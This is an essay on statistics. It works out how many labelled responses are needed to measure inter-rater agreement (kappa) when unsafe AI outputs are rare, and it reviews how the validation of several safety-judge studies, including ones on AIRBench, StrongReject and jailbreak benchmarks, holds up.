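Bujang and Baharum consider categories as rare as 1%, but only on a seven-category scale. One of their sample sizes for that scale is 9.4 times the size needed when the categories are equally common. They still generally advise doubling the sample when categories are not equally common, because most of the ratios they calculated were below two. Cesana and Antonelli call this advice too generic and want planners to calculate the sample size from the category frequencies they expect.

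Label frequencies can differ greatly within one study. Varmdal, Ellekjær and colleagues (2015), in *Inter-rater reliability of a national acute stroke register*, compared a nurse's reading of patient records with a Norwegian register. They cited Donner and Eliasziw's method as requiring 13 to 66 cases to distinguish a kappa of 0.4 from 0.9, and considered their 111 patients sufficient. But they used those patients to check 51 variables. For whether the patient had had an earlier stroke, the 95% interval for kappa ran from 0.69 to 0.94. For the place where the stroke began, which was the same for nearly everyone, it ran from 0.21 to 0.96, although the two sources agreed on 96% of patients.

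With two labels, the doubling rule already fails at 10% prevalence. Testing a kappa of 0.4 against 0.6 takes 119 responses at an even split, so doubling gives 238, but Cesana and Antonelli's table lists 321. Neither their two-label table nor Cantor's goes below 10% prevalence, so neither covers an unsafe output that appears once in a hundred responses.

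## Repeating the calculation when unsafe outputs are rare

The published tables stop at 10% prevalence, but the formula behind them accepts any value. For a kappa of 0.6, the variance formula simplifies to

Q = 0.168 / [π(1 − π)] − 0.032

so Q grows roughly tenfold each time unsafe outputs become ten times rarer. The table gives the sample size for a half-width of 0.1 and for a test of a minimum kappa of 0.4 against an expected kappa of 0.6 (one-sided 5% test, 80% power). It also gives the number of responses that each rater should label unsafe.

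| Prevalence | Q | Responses for a half-width of 0.1 | Unsafe labels per rater | Responses for the test | Unsafe labels per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | 246 | 123 | 119 | 60 |
| 10% | 1.83 | 705 | 71 | 321 | 32 |
| 5% | 3.50 | 1,347 | 67 | 604 | 30 |
| 1% | 16.9 | 6,507 | 65 | 2,875 | 29 |
| 0.1% | 168 | 64,592 | 65 | 28,439 | 28 |

If 0.1% of responses are unsafe, which is close to the rate of disallowed sexual content in the ChatGPT traffic, two raters who need a minute per response would each have to read for about 1,080 hours, or 27 full working weeks. At the rate for self-harm, one in 27,000, each would have to read about 1.7 million responses.

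### Why about 65 unsafe cases are always needed

The number of responses rises steeply, but the number of unsafe labels per rater hardly changes below 10% prevalence. When π is small, 1 − π is close to 1, and the part of Q that does not contain π is too small to matter. That leaves

Q ≈ κ(1 − κ)(2 − κ) / (2π)

The sample size is Q divided by the square of the standard error (SE) the team wants. Multiplying both sides by π gives

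Nπ ≈ κ(1 − κ)(2 − κ) / (2 × SE²)

The right-hand side no longer depends on prevalence. A half-width of 0.1 means a standard error of 0.1/1.96, or 0.051. For a kappa of 0.6, the right-hand side is then 0.168/0.0026, or about 65.

Kappa itself behaves in the same way. Call the number of responses that both raters label unsafe a, and the number on which they disagree d. When unsafe labels are rare, kappa is very nearly

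κ ≈ 2a / (2a + d)

Responses that both raters call safe do not appear in this expression, so thousands more of them add almost nothing to what the team knows about agreement. With 65 unsafe labels per rater and a kappa of 0.6, the raters should agree on about 39 unsafe responses and disagree on about 52. The estimate of kappa depends on those 91 responses, whether they come from a pool of 6,500 or 65,000.

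The required number does not vary much with kappa. For a half-width of 0.1, it is about 74 unsafe labels per rater at a kappa of 0.4, 52 at 0.7 and 37 at 0.8. No value of kappa requires more than about 74.

A team that measures sensitivity instead of agreement faces the same limit. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, calculates that estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points requires about 145 unsafe responses with one of the standard methods. At 1% prevalence, the team would have to label about 14,500 responses to find that many.

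All these figures apply only to independent responses. If several responses come from the same prompt, Anglin's correction divides the number of responses by a design effect, 1 + ρ(B − 1), where B is the number of responses per prompt and ρ measures how similar responses to the same prompt are. Suppose the 65 unsafe responses come from 13 prompts, five from each, and ρ is 0.1, the value in Anglin's simulations. The design effect is then 1.4, and the 65 responses are equivalent to about 46 independent ones.

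### What happens with 200 responses

Teams usually label a few hundred responses, not 6,500. The first row of the next table gives the formula's half-width for 200 responses and a true kappa of 0.6. The other rows give the probability of each kind of result, calculated directly from the chances that both raters, one rater or neither labels a response unsafe.

| 200 responses, true kappa 0.6 | 10% prevalence | 1% prevalence | 0.1% prevalence |
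|---|---|---|---|
| Half-width from the formula | 0.19 | 0.57 | 1.80 |
| No unsafe labels at all: kappa undefined | under 0.1% | 6% | 76% |
| Unsafe labels, but none shared: kappa zero or just below | under 0.1% | 24% | 13% |
| All unsafe labels shared: kappa exactly 1 | under 0.1% | 14% | 10% |
| Some shared, some disputed | over 99.9% | 56% | 2% |

If outputs were evenly split between safe and unsafe, the interval's half-width would be 0.11. At 1% prevalence, the formula gives an interval from 0.03 to 1.17, although kappa cannot exceed 1. At 0.1% prevalence, the result is meaningless.

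Kappa is undefined when neither rater labels any response unsafe, because chance agreement is then 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. Some software prints an error in this case. Reporting "100% agreement" instead would provide no evidence that the raters would recognise an unsafe response, because they have not agreed on one.

The "none shared" and "all shared" outcomes are more dangerous because they give the team a number that looks like a finding. The first two rows of probabilities add up to the chance that the two raters never label the same response unsafe, which is about 30% at 1% prevalence and 89% at 0.1%. The same two raters, with a true kappa of 0.6, could get a kappa of 0 in one audit and 1 in the next.

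Which of these results a team gets depends on a few labels. If both raters label the same two responses unsafe and agree on the rest, kappa is 1. If one rater changes one of those labels to safe, kappa falls to 0.66. If the same rater changes the other one too, kappa is 0, although raw agreement is still 99%. In the balanced table of 200 responses at the start, one such change lowers kappa only from 0.80 to 0.79.

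### Intervals for a handful of cases

The usual interval for kappa is least reliable when unsafe outputs are rare. If the raters agree on every unsafe label, the corrected formula of Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt gives a standard error of zero, so the 95% interval runs from 1 to 1. If one rater labels nothing unsafe and the other labels two responses unsafe, the standard error is again zero, and the interval runs from 0 to 0. At 1% prevalence and a true kappa of 0.6, about 38% of audits with 200 responses would produce an interval that has zero or almost zero width and excludes the true value. Another 6% would produce no interval.

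Better methods exist for simple proportions, and we can adapt them to kappa. Of the responses that at least one rater called unsafe, both raters called a proportion q unsafe. This proportion has an exact binomial interval. When unsafe labels are rare, kappa is close to 2q/(1 + q), so putting the two ends of the interval for q into that expression gives an interval for kappa.

A Bayesian interval combines the observed counts with a prior, which is how plausible each value was before the labelling. The last column below uses a prior under which all possible divisions of the responses among the table's four cells are equally plausible.

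| Unsafe labels among 200 responses | Kappa | Usual interval | Exact interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two shared, none disputed | 1 | 1 to 1 | 0.27 to 1 | 0.33 to 0.97 |
| One shared, one disputed | 0.66 | 0.05 to 1.28 | 0.02 to 0.99 | 0.13 to 0.89 |
| None shared, two labels from one rater | 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.91 | 0.01 to 0.75 |

With only two cases, the exact intervals should be wide, and they rule out very little. The Bayesian intervals are narrower partly because the prior adds information beyond the labels. An equally conventional prior, which treats all values of q as equally plausible, gives an interval from 0.45 to 1.00 for two shared labels, so changing the prior alone raises the lower end from 0.33 to 0.45. With 91 relevant responses, the choice of prior would hardly matter.

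Bootstrapping is a popular alternative because it needs no formula. The computer repeatedly draws 200 responses with replacement from the 200 labelled ones and calculates kappa for each new sample. The middle 95% of those kappas form the interval. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) recommend this method for Fleiss' kappa in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*. In their simulations with three or more raters, bootstrap intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time, while the usual large-sample intervals often did much worse, even with 1,000 cases. Gwet also argues in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* that the usual variance is invalid for confidence intervals.

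But Zapf and colleagues simulated categories with probabilities between 10% and 50%. The bootstrap also cannot produce kinds of disagreement that are missing from the original sample. If both raters labelled the same two responses unsafe and agreed on all the others, about 13% of the bootstrap samples contain neither response, which leaves kappa undefined, and kappa is 1 in the rest. The bootstrap interval therefore runs from 1 to 1, as the usual interval does.

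Anglin tested a fix for this problem in which the analyst adds one invented case to each of the four cells before resampling, so that every kind of agreement and disagreement can occur. The simulations used F1, which combines precision and sensitivity and equals 2a/(2a + d). The same expression approximates kappa when unsafe labels are rare. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. At 10% prevalence and with 30 to 100 texts, coverage rarely reached even 90% with the plain bootstrap, but it was almost always about 95% with the added cases.

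With 200 responses and only two unsafe ones, the repair adds one shared and two disputed cases to the two real ones. By a rough calculation, the resulting interval runs from 0 to 1. This fairly reflects how little two unsafe responses can show about agreement, but a team could tell that without computing the interval.

Simulations of the simpler problem of estimating how often a rare event happens confirm that the count of events matters more than their rarity. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) simulated events with a probability of one in a million. When samples were large enough to contain five events on average, the usual interval contained the true probability only about 87% of the time. The Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate slightly towards 50%, contained it 96% of the time, and the exact interval 98%. With 30 expected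 events, the usual interval reached 93%. Five events in five million cases are a little too few for the usual method, so two unsafe responses in 200 are certainly too few.

### Choosing a sample size without knowing the prevalence

The calculations so far assume a known prevalence, but a team often runs an audit because it does not know how common unsafe outputs are. Cesana and Antonelli advise planners to calculate the sample size for several patterns, from an even split to an intermediate one. (They write in their discussion that the required sample grows as the categories become more even, but their table shows that it shrinks.) For a category that might turn up once in 30 responses or once in 1,000, assuming an "intermediate" pattern would give a sample size that is far too small.

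A small pilot does not estimate prevalence precisely enough to set the sample size. Two unsafe responses in a pilot of 200 are compatible with prevalences from 0.12% to 3.57%. For a half-width of 0.1 and a kappa of 0.6, the required sample size would be about 54,000 at the lowest of these prevalences and 1,900 at the highest.

AgreeStat's *Cohen's Kappa Paradoxes Make Sample Size Calculation Impossible* presents a more radical objection, based on Gwet's work on the variance of kappa. Standard errors ordinarily shrink towards zero as the sample grows, but with two raters the largest possible standard error of kappa never falls below about 0.31, however many cases they label. A standard error of 0.31 gives a confidence interval with a half-width of about 0.6, so if the article's title is right, none of the sample sizes above can be trusted.

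The arithmetic is correct, and an example shows why the standard error has a floor. When both raters call one response unsafe, disagree on another and call 198 safe, the standard error of kappa is 0.315. Increasing the number of safe responses from 198 to 19,998 lowers it only to 0.314, because there are still only two responses that either rater called unsafe.

But that comparison changes both the prevalence and the sample size. One shared and one disputed label amount to an average of 1.5 unsafe labels per rater, which is 0.75% of 200 responses but only 0.0075% of 20,000. If the prevalence stays at 1%, a sample of 20,000 contains about 200 unsafe responses, and the standard error for a kappa of 0.6 is about 0.03. A team that knows the prevalence even roughly can therefore plan its sample size. If the team knows nothing about the prevalence, AgreeStat is right that no fixed sample size guarantees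 a precise kappa, because unsafe outputs could be too rare for whatever size the team chooses.

The team can avoid this guess by fixing the number of unsafe labels instead of the number of responses. The raters work through randomly chosen responses until they have 91 that at least one rater labelled unsafe. The exact interval for q remains valid under this rule, and the half-width for kappa will be close to 0.1 at any low prevalence, provided the team sets the number in advance and does not stop when kappa looks good. The raters would still read about 6,500 responses at 1% prevalence and about 65,000 at 0.1%, unless the team draws a sample in which unsafe outputs are more common.

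### Simulations that defend small samples

Education researchers have debated this question for some years because they also label small samples of text and generalise to large ones. In *Can We Rely on IRR?*, Eagan, Rogers and colleagues (2017) simulated pairs of raters who labelled 10,000 items, with true kappas between 0.3 and 1. They then drew a small sample from each set and counted how often its kappa exceeded 0.65, a common pass mark, even though the kappa for all 10,000 items did not. With samples of 200, this happened in 6% of runs when the label applied to half of the items, 12% at a prevalence of 10%, 18% at 5% and 36% at 1%. With samples of 800, it still happened in 20% of runs at a prevalence of 1%.

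In *A Less Overconservative Method for Reliability Estimation for Cohen's Kappa*, He, Baker and colleagues replied that this test was too strict because it treats a true kappa of 0.64 with a sample kappa of 0.66 as just as serious an error as a true kappa of 0.30 with a sample kappa of 0.71. They instead fixed the true kappa at various distances below the pass mark and counted how often a sample would pass. With 200 cases, raters whose true kappa was 0.6 reached a sample kappa of 0.7 only 3.2% of the time. They concluded that the sample sizes researchers usually use are often adequate.

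Their criticism is fair, but their simulation covers only common labels. Each simulated population began with 200 items that two raters labelled as if by tossing coins. The program then added agreements and disagreements until kappa reached its target. Each agreement was equally likely to be "present" or "absent", so the prevalence was always close to 50%. They mention that kappa behaves badly at very low prevalence, but did not vary the prevalence.

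The last column of the table shows the results of applying the paper's criterion at 1% prevalence, with the same pass mark of 0.7 and 200 responses. An undefined kappa counts as a fail.

| True kappa | Chance of passing at about 50% prevalence (He and colleagues) | Chance of passing at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 16% | 35% |
| 0.60 | 3.2% | 29% |
| 0.50 | under 0.1% | 19% |
| 0.40 | under 0.1% | 11% |

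Raters with a true kappa of 0.4, which most teams would consider too low, would pass about one audit in nine. Good raters, with a true kappa of 0.9, would miss the pass mark or get no kappa at all in about 28% of audits.

He and colleagues suggest that a cautious team can raise the pass mark instead of labelling more cases. This works well at 50% prevalence. With 200 cases and a pass mark of 0.75, raters with a true kappa of 0.65 pass only 2.4% of the time. At 1% prevalence, the same raters would pass about 32% of the time, hardly less than with a pass mark of 0.7. With so few unsafe labels, kappa can take only a few values, and many of the samples that pass have a kappa of exactly 1.

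Eagan and colleagues do not explain how they treated samples in which neither rater applied the code, which would be most samples at 1% prevalence and 20 items. Their figures also depend on how many of the simulated raters had true kappas just below the pass mark. However, the steep rise in errors at low prevalence does not depend on these details, since it also appears under He and colleagues' criterion.

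### Nineteen bad items in 348

Tang and Qu (2026) faced this problem with real data when they asked, in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, whether language models could replace people in checking benchmark items. Each item is a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, one of which is meant to be acceptable. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs. The bad items that a checker should find were the 19 pairs (5.5%) in which no more than half of the judges chose the sentence that the benchmark's creators intended.

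Before running the models, Tang and Qu committed to comparing the best model checker with a three-person panel, using F1 for finding bad items. The model scored 0.077 lower, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.304 lower to 0.150 higher. The model could have been far worse than the panel or clearly better, and Tang and Qu recorded the result as only a "weak pass" for their hypothesis.

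This interval is for a difference between two F1 scores rather than for a single kappa, and a difference is harder to estimate than a single score. But both kinds of interval are wide when there are few bad items, and only 19 of the 348 judged pairs here were bad. If the half-width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, distinguishing a difference of 0.077 from zero would take about 165 bad items, or roughly 3,000 pairs at the same prevalence.

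The study could still detect a large failure. When the models had to choose the more natural sentence in each pair, they agreed with the majority of human judges on 94–95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. A checker that approved every pair would have scored about the same. But the models found only 9–20% of the bad items, while a single person found 47%.

A larger French dataset, with 112 bad items among 1,693 pairs, gave clearer comparisons. Five of the seven model checkers scored below a panel of five people, with intervals for the difference that excluded zero. Bad items made up 6.6% of the French dataset, only slightly more than in the English one, but there were almost six times as many of them.

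## Testing whether agreement on a balanced set holds in natural traffic

Measuring a kappa of 0.6 to within 0.1 takes about 65,000 responses when 0.1% of them are unsafe, but only 246 when half are. The usual shortcut is therefore to collect a set with many unsafe responses, measure kappa on it, and assume the result holds in ordinary use.

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) checked its judge on 300 responses, half of which the judge had called unsafe. Of 314 English responses from another model, the same judge called only 9 unsafe. The paper describes the human labels as closely consistent with the judge's because people called 136 of the 300 unsafe and the judge called 150. But these totals don't show whether they chose the same responses, and they could have disagreed on anywhere from 14 to 286 of them.

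Kappa can change with label frequencies even though it corrects for them, so a value measured on one pool may not hold in another. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, describes kappa as "robust to label imbalance", but a short derivation shows that it is not.

### Kappa from prevalence and error rates

Let θ be the true share of unsafe responses. Both raters have the same sensitivity s, the share of unsafe responses they label unsafe, and the same specificity c, the share of safe responses they label safe. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one rater on a response makes a mistake by the other no more likely. Each rater then labels this share of the pool unsafe:

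p = θs + (1 − θ)(1 − c)

Both raters label the same response unsafe with probability

p₁₁ = θs² + (1 − θ)(1 − c)²

The raters disagree on a share 2(p − p₁₁) of responses and would disagree on 2p(1 − p) by chance. Kappa is one minus the ratio of the two, which gives

κ = (p₁₁ − p²) / [p(1 − p)]

Substituting the expressions for p and p₁₁ turns the numerator into θ(1 − θ)(s + c − 1)², so

κ = θ(1 − θ)(s + c − 1)² / [p(1 − p)]

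The table applies this formula to raters who catch 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flag 1% of safe ones.

| Prevalence | Raw agreement | Share of a rater's flags that are real | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.0% | 99% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 96.4% | 91% | 0.80 |
| 1% | 97.9% | 48% | 0.42 |
| 0.1% | 98.0% | 8% | 0.07 |

The raters' accuracy is the same in every row. At 0.1% prevalence, a pool of 100,000 responses contains 100 unsafe ones. Each rater flags 90 of those and 999 of the safe ones, for a total of 1,089. The two raters have about 81 correct flags in common but only about 10 false ones, so the other rater also flagged only about 91 of each rater's 1,089 responses. When unsafe responses are rare, kappa is roughly the sensitivity multiplied by the share of flags that are correct.

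Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, did the same calculation for raters with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Raw agreement is 82% at every prevalence, while kappa falls from 0.64 at 50% prevalence to 0.39 at 10% and 0.07 at 1%. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, plotted kappa for four other combinations of sensitivity and specificity and found the same kind of curve, with low kappa when prevalence is very low or very high.

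A small veterinary sample shows how much the balance between categories can change kappa. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two examiners who judged whether 60 dogs were fit for breeding by looking at their left eyes. They agreed on 53 dogs, rating 52 as fit and one as unfit, and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the 53 agreements on paper so that the two ratings were about equally common, kappa rose to 0.77. That figure illustrates the arithmetic and doesn't estimate real performance, because examiners might agree less often on a group of dogs that was actually balanced.

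Whether or not this dependence is a fault of kappa, a team cannot apply a kappa from a balanced set to natural traffic without using the error rates to recalculate it.

### The false-positive rate needed in traffic

If only 0.1% of responses are unsafe and each rater catches 90% of them, keeping kappa at 0.80 requires that each rater wrongly flag no more than about one in 9,000 safe responses. On a balanced set, kappa would be nearly the same for raters who wrongly flag safe responses much more often.

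| Safe responses wrongly flagged | Kappa at 50% prevalence | Kappa at 1% | Kappa at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| 1 in 9,000 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

With 200 balanced responses, the confidence interval for kappa is about ±0.08, so the team cannot tell 0.80 from 0.82. Counting false flags directly does not help much, because the set has only 100 safe responses. A rater who wrongly flags 1% of safe responses has about a 37% chance of flagging none of those 100.

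By the rule of three, a rater must label about 27,000 safe responses without a false flag to show, with 95% confidence, that their false-flag rate is at most one in 9,000. At a minute each, that takes 450 hours. If the rater makes one false flag, the required sample rises to about 43,000. A rater needs a true rate well below the target to have a good chance of passing. A rater with a true rate of one in 90,000 has about a 74% chance of labeling all 27,000 without a false flag.

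All these figures assume that raters make errors independently, which is doubtful when they have had the same training and read the same misleading responses. Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* that earlier simulations of agreement treated raters as independent, although raters who judge the same cases tend to make correlated decisions.

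Correlated errors raise kappa without making the labels more accurate. For the raters with a kappa of 0.07 at 0.1% prevalence, kappa would be 0.53 if half of each rater's false flags fell on the same safe responses. If all of them did, kappa would be 0.99, and still only 8% of the flags would be correct. A high kappa in traffic can therefore mean either that the raters make few false flags or that they make the same ones.

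### The AIRBench validation study

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, looked for prompts that make a model fail only occasionally. They ran the 5,694 prompts of the safety benchmark AIRBench many times on two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. GPT-4o-mini, the judge, gave each response one of five labels, three of which counted as failures: harmful content, a failure to disengage from a harmful task ("non-refusal"), and garbled text containing harmful material.

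To validate the judge, one of the two authors scored 200 responses, 100 from each model, without seeing the judge's labels. AIRBench scores are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the study counted 0 and 0.5 as failures. The judge and the author agreed on 80.0% of responses, with a kappa of 0.598. The judge's flags had a precision of 81.1% and a recall (sensitivity) of 76.0%. Only one table of counts fits these figures.

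| | Author: failure | Author: no failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: failure** | 73 | 17 | 90 |
| **Judge: no failure** | 23 | 87 | 110 |
| **Total** | 96 | 104 | 200 |

The author labeled 48% of the sample as failures, so it is nearly balanced. The 95% interval for kappa is about 0.49 to 0.71, which makes the estimate reasonably precise for responses like these. However, it measures the judge's agreement with only one person.

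The judge flagged 17 of the 104 responses that the author considered acceptable, a false-positive rate of 16% (95% interval roughly 10% to 25%). That rate cannot hold in the main experiment, where the judge called only 7.5% of Qwen's responses and 0.63% of Gemma's unsafe. A judge that flagged 16% of safe responses, and a larger share of unsafe ones, would call at least 16% of any pool unsafe. Correcting Gemma's failure rate in the usual way, with the error rates from the 200 responses, would make it negative.

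How the 200 responses were selected therefore matters a lot, but the paper says only that they were "drawn from the AIRBench experiments". They can't be a simple random sample of the main runs. A random 100 responses from each model would have included about eight that the judge had flagged, but the validation sample had 90.

Perhaps the researchers chose the responses by the judge's label, or took them from runs with more failures. In an earlier paper, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) found a failure rate of 19.5% for the same Gemma model on about 90 AIRBench prompts, counting the same three labels as failures. That is about 30 times the rate in the later study, so the failure rate evidently depends heavily on the prompts and settings.

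If the researchers sampled flagged and unflagged responses separately and at random, the precision of 81% would be a fair estimate for the main runs, but the recall of 76% would not. The author found failures in 23 of the 110 unflagged responses, or 21%. If the same share of unflagged responses in the main runs were failures, the judge's recall would be about 24% for Qwen and 2% for Gemma, and Gemma would fail more than 30 times as often as reported. The sample more likely contained an unusual number of difficult cases, but the published numbers are not enough to confirm this.

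They also don't determine the judge's kappa on Gemma's responses. Assuming recall is 76%, kappa would be about 0.78 if 81% of the judge's flags were correct, 0.60 if half were, and 0.18 if a tenth were. The longer Gemma run produced about 5,400 flags, and reading a random 100 of them would have narrowed this range considerably.

Broadwater and Broadwater acknowledge that judging errors affect their results. They use the judge mainly to rank prompts, which is less demanding than estimating a failure rate. The validation gives some support for that use but almost none for taking 0.63% as Gemma's true failure rate.

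### Two judges with and without a safety prompt

The same study compared two automatic criteria on Qwen's answers to 313 prompts from another benchmark, StrongReject. One was the failure label described above, and the other was StrongReject's own rubric, with any score above zero counted as a failure. The researchers ran each prompt 25 times with a system prompt instructing the model to refuse harmful requests, and 25 times without it.

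| | With safety prompt | Without safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 7,825 | 7,825 |
| Failures by the judge's label | 46 | 485 |
| Failures by StrongReject's rubric | 102 | 466 |
| Failures by both (reconstructed) | about 29 | about 312 |
| Raw agreement | 98.8% | 95.8% |
| Kappa | 0.387 | 0.634 |

Raw agreement was higher with the safety prompt, but kappa was much lower. Broadwater and Broadwater attribute the low kappa to the extreme rarity of failures. That is part of the explanation, but the safety prompt also created a gap between the two criteria's failure counts. The counts were almost equal without the prompt, but with it the rubric counted more than twice as many failures as the judge's label. Given that gap, kappa could not have exceeded 0.62 even if the rubric had confirmed all 46 failures identified by the judge's label.

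Both verdicts came from GPT-4o-mini with different instructions, so their errors are probably correlated. Two unrelated judges with the same error rates would probably have agreed less.

### When the cases themselves change

The formula for kappa keeps sensitivity and specificity fixed while prevalence changes. But both are averages over easy and difficult cases, and the mix of these cases in a balanced set usually differs from the mix in natural traffic.

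Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale such as blood glucose. A test with some measurement error will mostly misclassify people close to the cut-off, so its error rates depend on how many such people the sample contains. The paper cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a statistically significant association between prevalence and a test's sensitivity or specificity.

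In a hypothetical example, researchers first evaluate a test for bacterial infection on 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. In the general population, where 10% of the patients are infected and many are borderline cases, sensitivity falls to 72% and specificity to 92%.

Two raters with these error rates would have a kappa of 0.88 in the clinic sample. Lowering only the prevalence to match the general population reduces the predicted kappa to 0.73. Using the general population's error rates as well reduces it to 0.30, so correcting for prevalence alone would miss most of the decline.

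The change can also go the other way. In *Measuring Diagnostic Agreement*, Langenbucher, Labouvie and Morgenstern (1996) compared diagnoses of drug dependence under the third and fourth editions of the American psychiatric manual (DSM) in 370 people who used various drugs. They computed kappa for everyone, then only for people with more than experimental use of the drug, and then only for those with at least one symptom of dependence on it.

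| Opiate dependence | Everyone | Regular users | At least one symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed under DSM-III | 17% | 51% | 73% |
| Specificity of DSM-III, taking DSM-IV as correct | 97% | 88% | 73% |
| Kappa | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Kappa was highest in the group where the diagnosis was least common. Most of the additional people in that group had never used opiates much, and they were easy to classify as not dependent under both editions. Using the error rates from the most severely affected group and changing only the prevalence would have given a predicted kappa of about 0.45 for everyone, half the real value.

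This study compared two sets of diagnostic rules rather than two raters, and even its lowest opiate rate is far above one in 100. But the same thing could well happen in an audit. In a balanced set built from jailbreak attempts, the safe responses are often partial refusals or vague answers to dangerous questions. Most safe responses in ordinary traffic are recipes, emails and computer code, which a rater would hardly ever flag. All 17 of the judge's false flags in the AIRBench validation were "non-refusals", responses the judge wrongly marked as engaging too far with a harmful request. That mistake would be rare in ordinary traffic because few conversations there include a harmful request.

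Suppose raters wrongly flag 1% of safe responses to dangerous requests and never flag any other safe response. If about one in 90 safe responses in traffic answers a dangerous request, the overall false-positive rate is about one in 9,000. Kappa at 0.1% prevalence is then 0.80, compared with 0.07 if the 1% rate applied to all safe responses. The team can estimate the 1% from the balanced set, but not how common safe responses to dangerous requests are in traffic or whether raters ever flag other safe responses.

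Raters' sensitivity may be lower in natural traffic, because the unsafe responses in a balanced set tend to be ones somebody has already recognised. If raters catch 95% of blatant failures but only 40% of subtle ones, their overall sensitivity falls from about 90% when 10% of failures are subtle to 62% when 60% are. Kappa would not fully reflect this decline, because both raters would tend to miss the same subtle failures.

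Evidence from model judges shows that error rates change with the material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for responses from four models under several kinds of attack. For one comparison, the researchers balanced harmful and harmless responses within every combination of model and attack, so differences in prevalence could not explain the results. The judges' accuracy still varied between combinations and was often close to chance.

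Those accuracies are not typical of ordinary use either. To save labelling time, the researchers had people label only responses that another automatic judge had flagged. The set therefore left out the many obvious refusals, and that judge had wrongly flagged every harmless response in it.

*MultiBreak* found a similar dependence on the model under test. Its GPT-based judge agreed with people much less on responses from DeepSeek and Qwen3 than on those from other models. A judge validated on one model's responses may therefore agree with people less on another's, even if failures are equally common in both. Another judge, LlamaGuard, flagged many harmless answers that the GPT-based judge did not.

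### The case for balanced sets

The obvious remedy is to validate raters on the kind of material they will label, but for a rare failure this requires the very large samples that the balanced set was meant to avoid. In *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* (1988), Thompson and Walter advised researchers to run reliability studies in populations where the condition is about as common as in the intended setting. Usher-Smith and colleagues give similar advice for diagnostic tests.

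According to *Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering* (2020), Lantz and Nebenzahl proposed designing studies with balanced prevalence so that uneven labels do not depress kappa.

A balanced set does test whether people can apply the definition of "unsafe", and it does so with relatively few labels. In the AIRBench validation, the judge labelled 77 responses "non-refusal", which was supposed to correspond to the middle score of 0.5, but the author gave only 3 of them that score and gave 57 the lowest score. The researchers concluded that the judge could not reproduce the three-level scale and used only its verdict on whether a response failed. A random sample of 200 Gemma responses would have contained about one flagged response and could not have revealed the problem.

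Balanced sets are also good for checking whether training raters improves agreement. An earlier AIRBench validation, done before the author was trained on the scoring rules, gave a kappa of 0.484. After the training, the same counting method gave 0.580. Other differences between the two rounds may have contributed to the increase, but a team can repeat such a comparison in a few hours of work.

A balanced set may contain unusually difficult cases, so a low kappa on it does not prove that agreement in traffic will be low. A high kappa shows that the raters can separate the two kinds of response in the set. *The Kappa Coefficient and the Prevalence of a Diagnosis* (2018) argues that kappa alone is not a general measure of how reproducible a diagnosis is. Reporting the full table of counts and how the team chose the cases would help readers of an audit work out the error rates and judge where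 they might apply.

The team can then check the false-positive rate against a random sample of traffic. If the estimate from the balanced set is 1%, a rater who reads 1,000 random responses should wrongly flag about 10. If the rater flags none, the rate in traffic is almost certainly below 0.3%, and the 1% estimate does not hold there. Kappa in traffic would still be uncertain. With a sensitivity of 90%, independent errors and a prevalence of 0.1%, a false-positive rate between 0 and 0.3% gives a kappa anywhere from about 0.90 down to 0.21.

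## Choosing an agreement measure for rare failures

Two raters can give the same label to 99% of responses and still have a kappa near zero if unsafe outputs are rare. Researchers who get this result often attribute it to a flaw in kappa and report a different measure, which is usually much higher. The higher number is less reassuring if it comes mostly from responses that both raters called safe.

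### The paradox and the replies to it

In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti called the combination of high raw agreement and low kappa a paradox. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* makes two criticisms of kappa. The first is that kappa calculates chance agreement from the label frequencies alone, so it gives two raters no credit for their skill when they correctly judge nearly everything to be safe. The second is that it corrects for chance as if raters guessed every label, which real raters don't do.

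Werner Vach (2005) and Helena Kraemer defended kappa, arguing that when nearly all cases in a pool are alike, the raters' task is to separate the few exceptions from the rest, and a low kappa correctly shows that they do this poorly. Vanbelle and colleagues make a related distinction between "agreement", which is how close two assessments are, and "reliability", which is how well an assessment tells patients apart within a particular population.

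The dog-breeding data from Kowalska and colleagues show that kappa can be high even when a label is rare. For the left eyes, where kappa was 0.18, one examiner rated two of the 60 dogs unfit, the other rated seven, and they agreed on only one of these dogs. For the right eyes, where kappa was 0.91, one examiner rated six of the 58 dogs unfit, the other rated seven, and they agreed on six.

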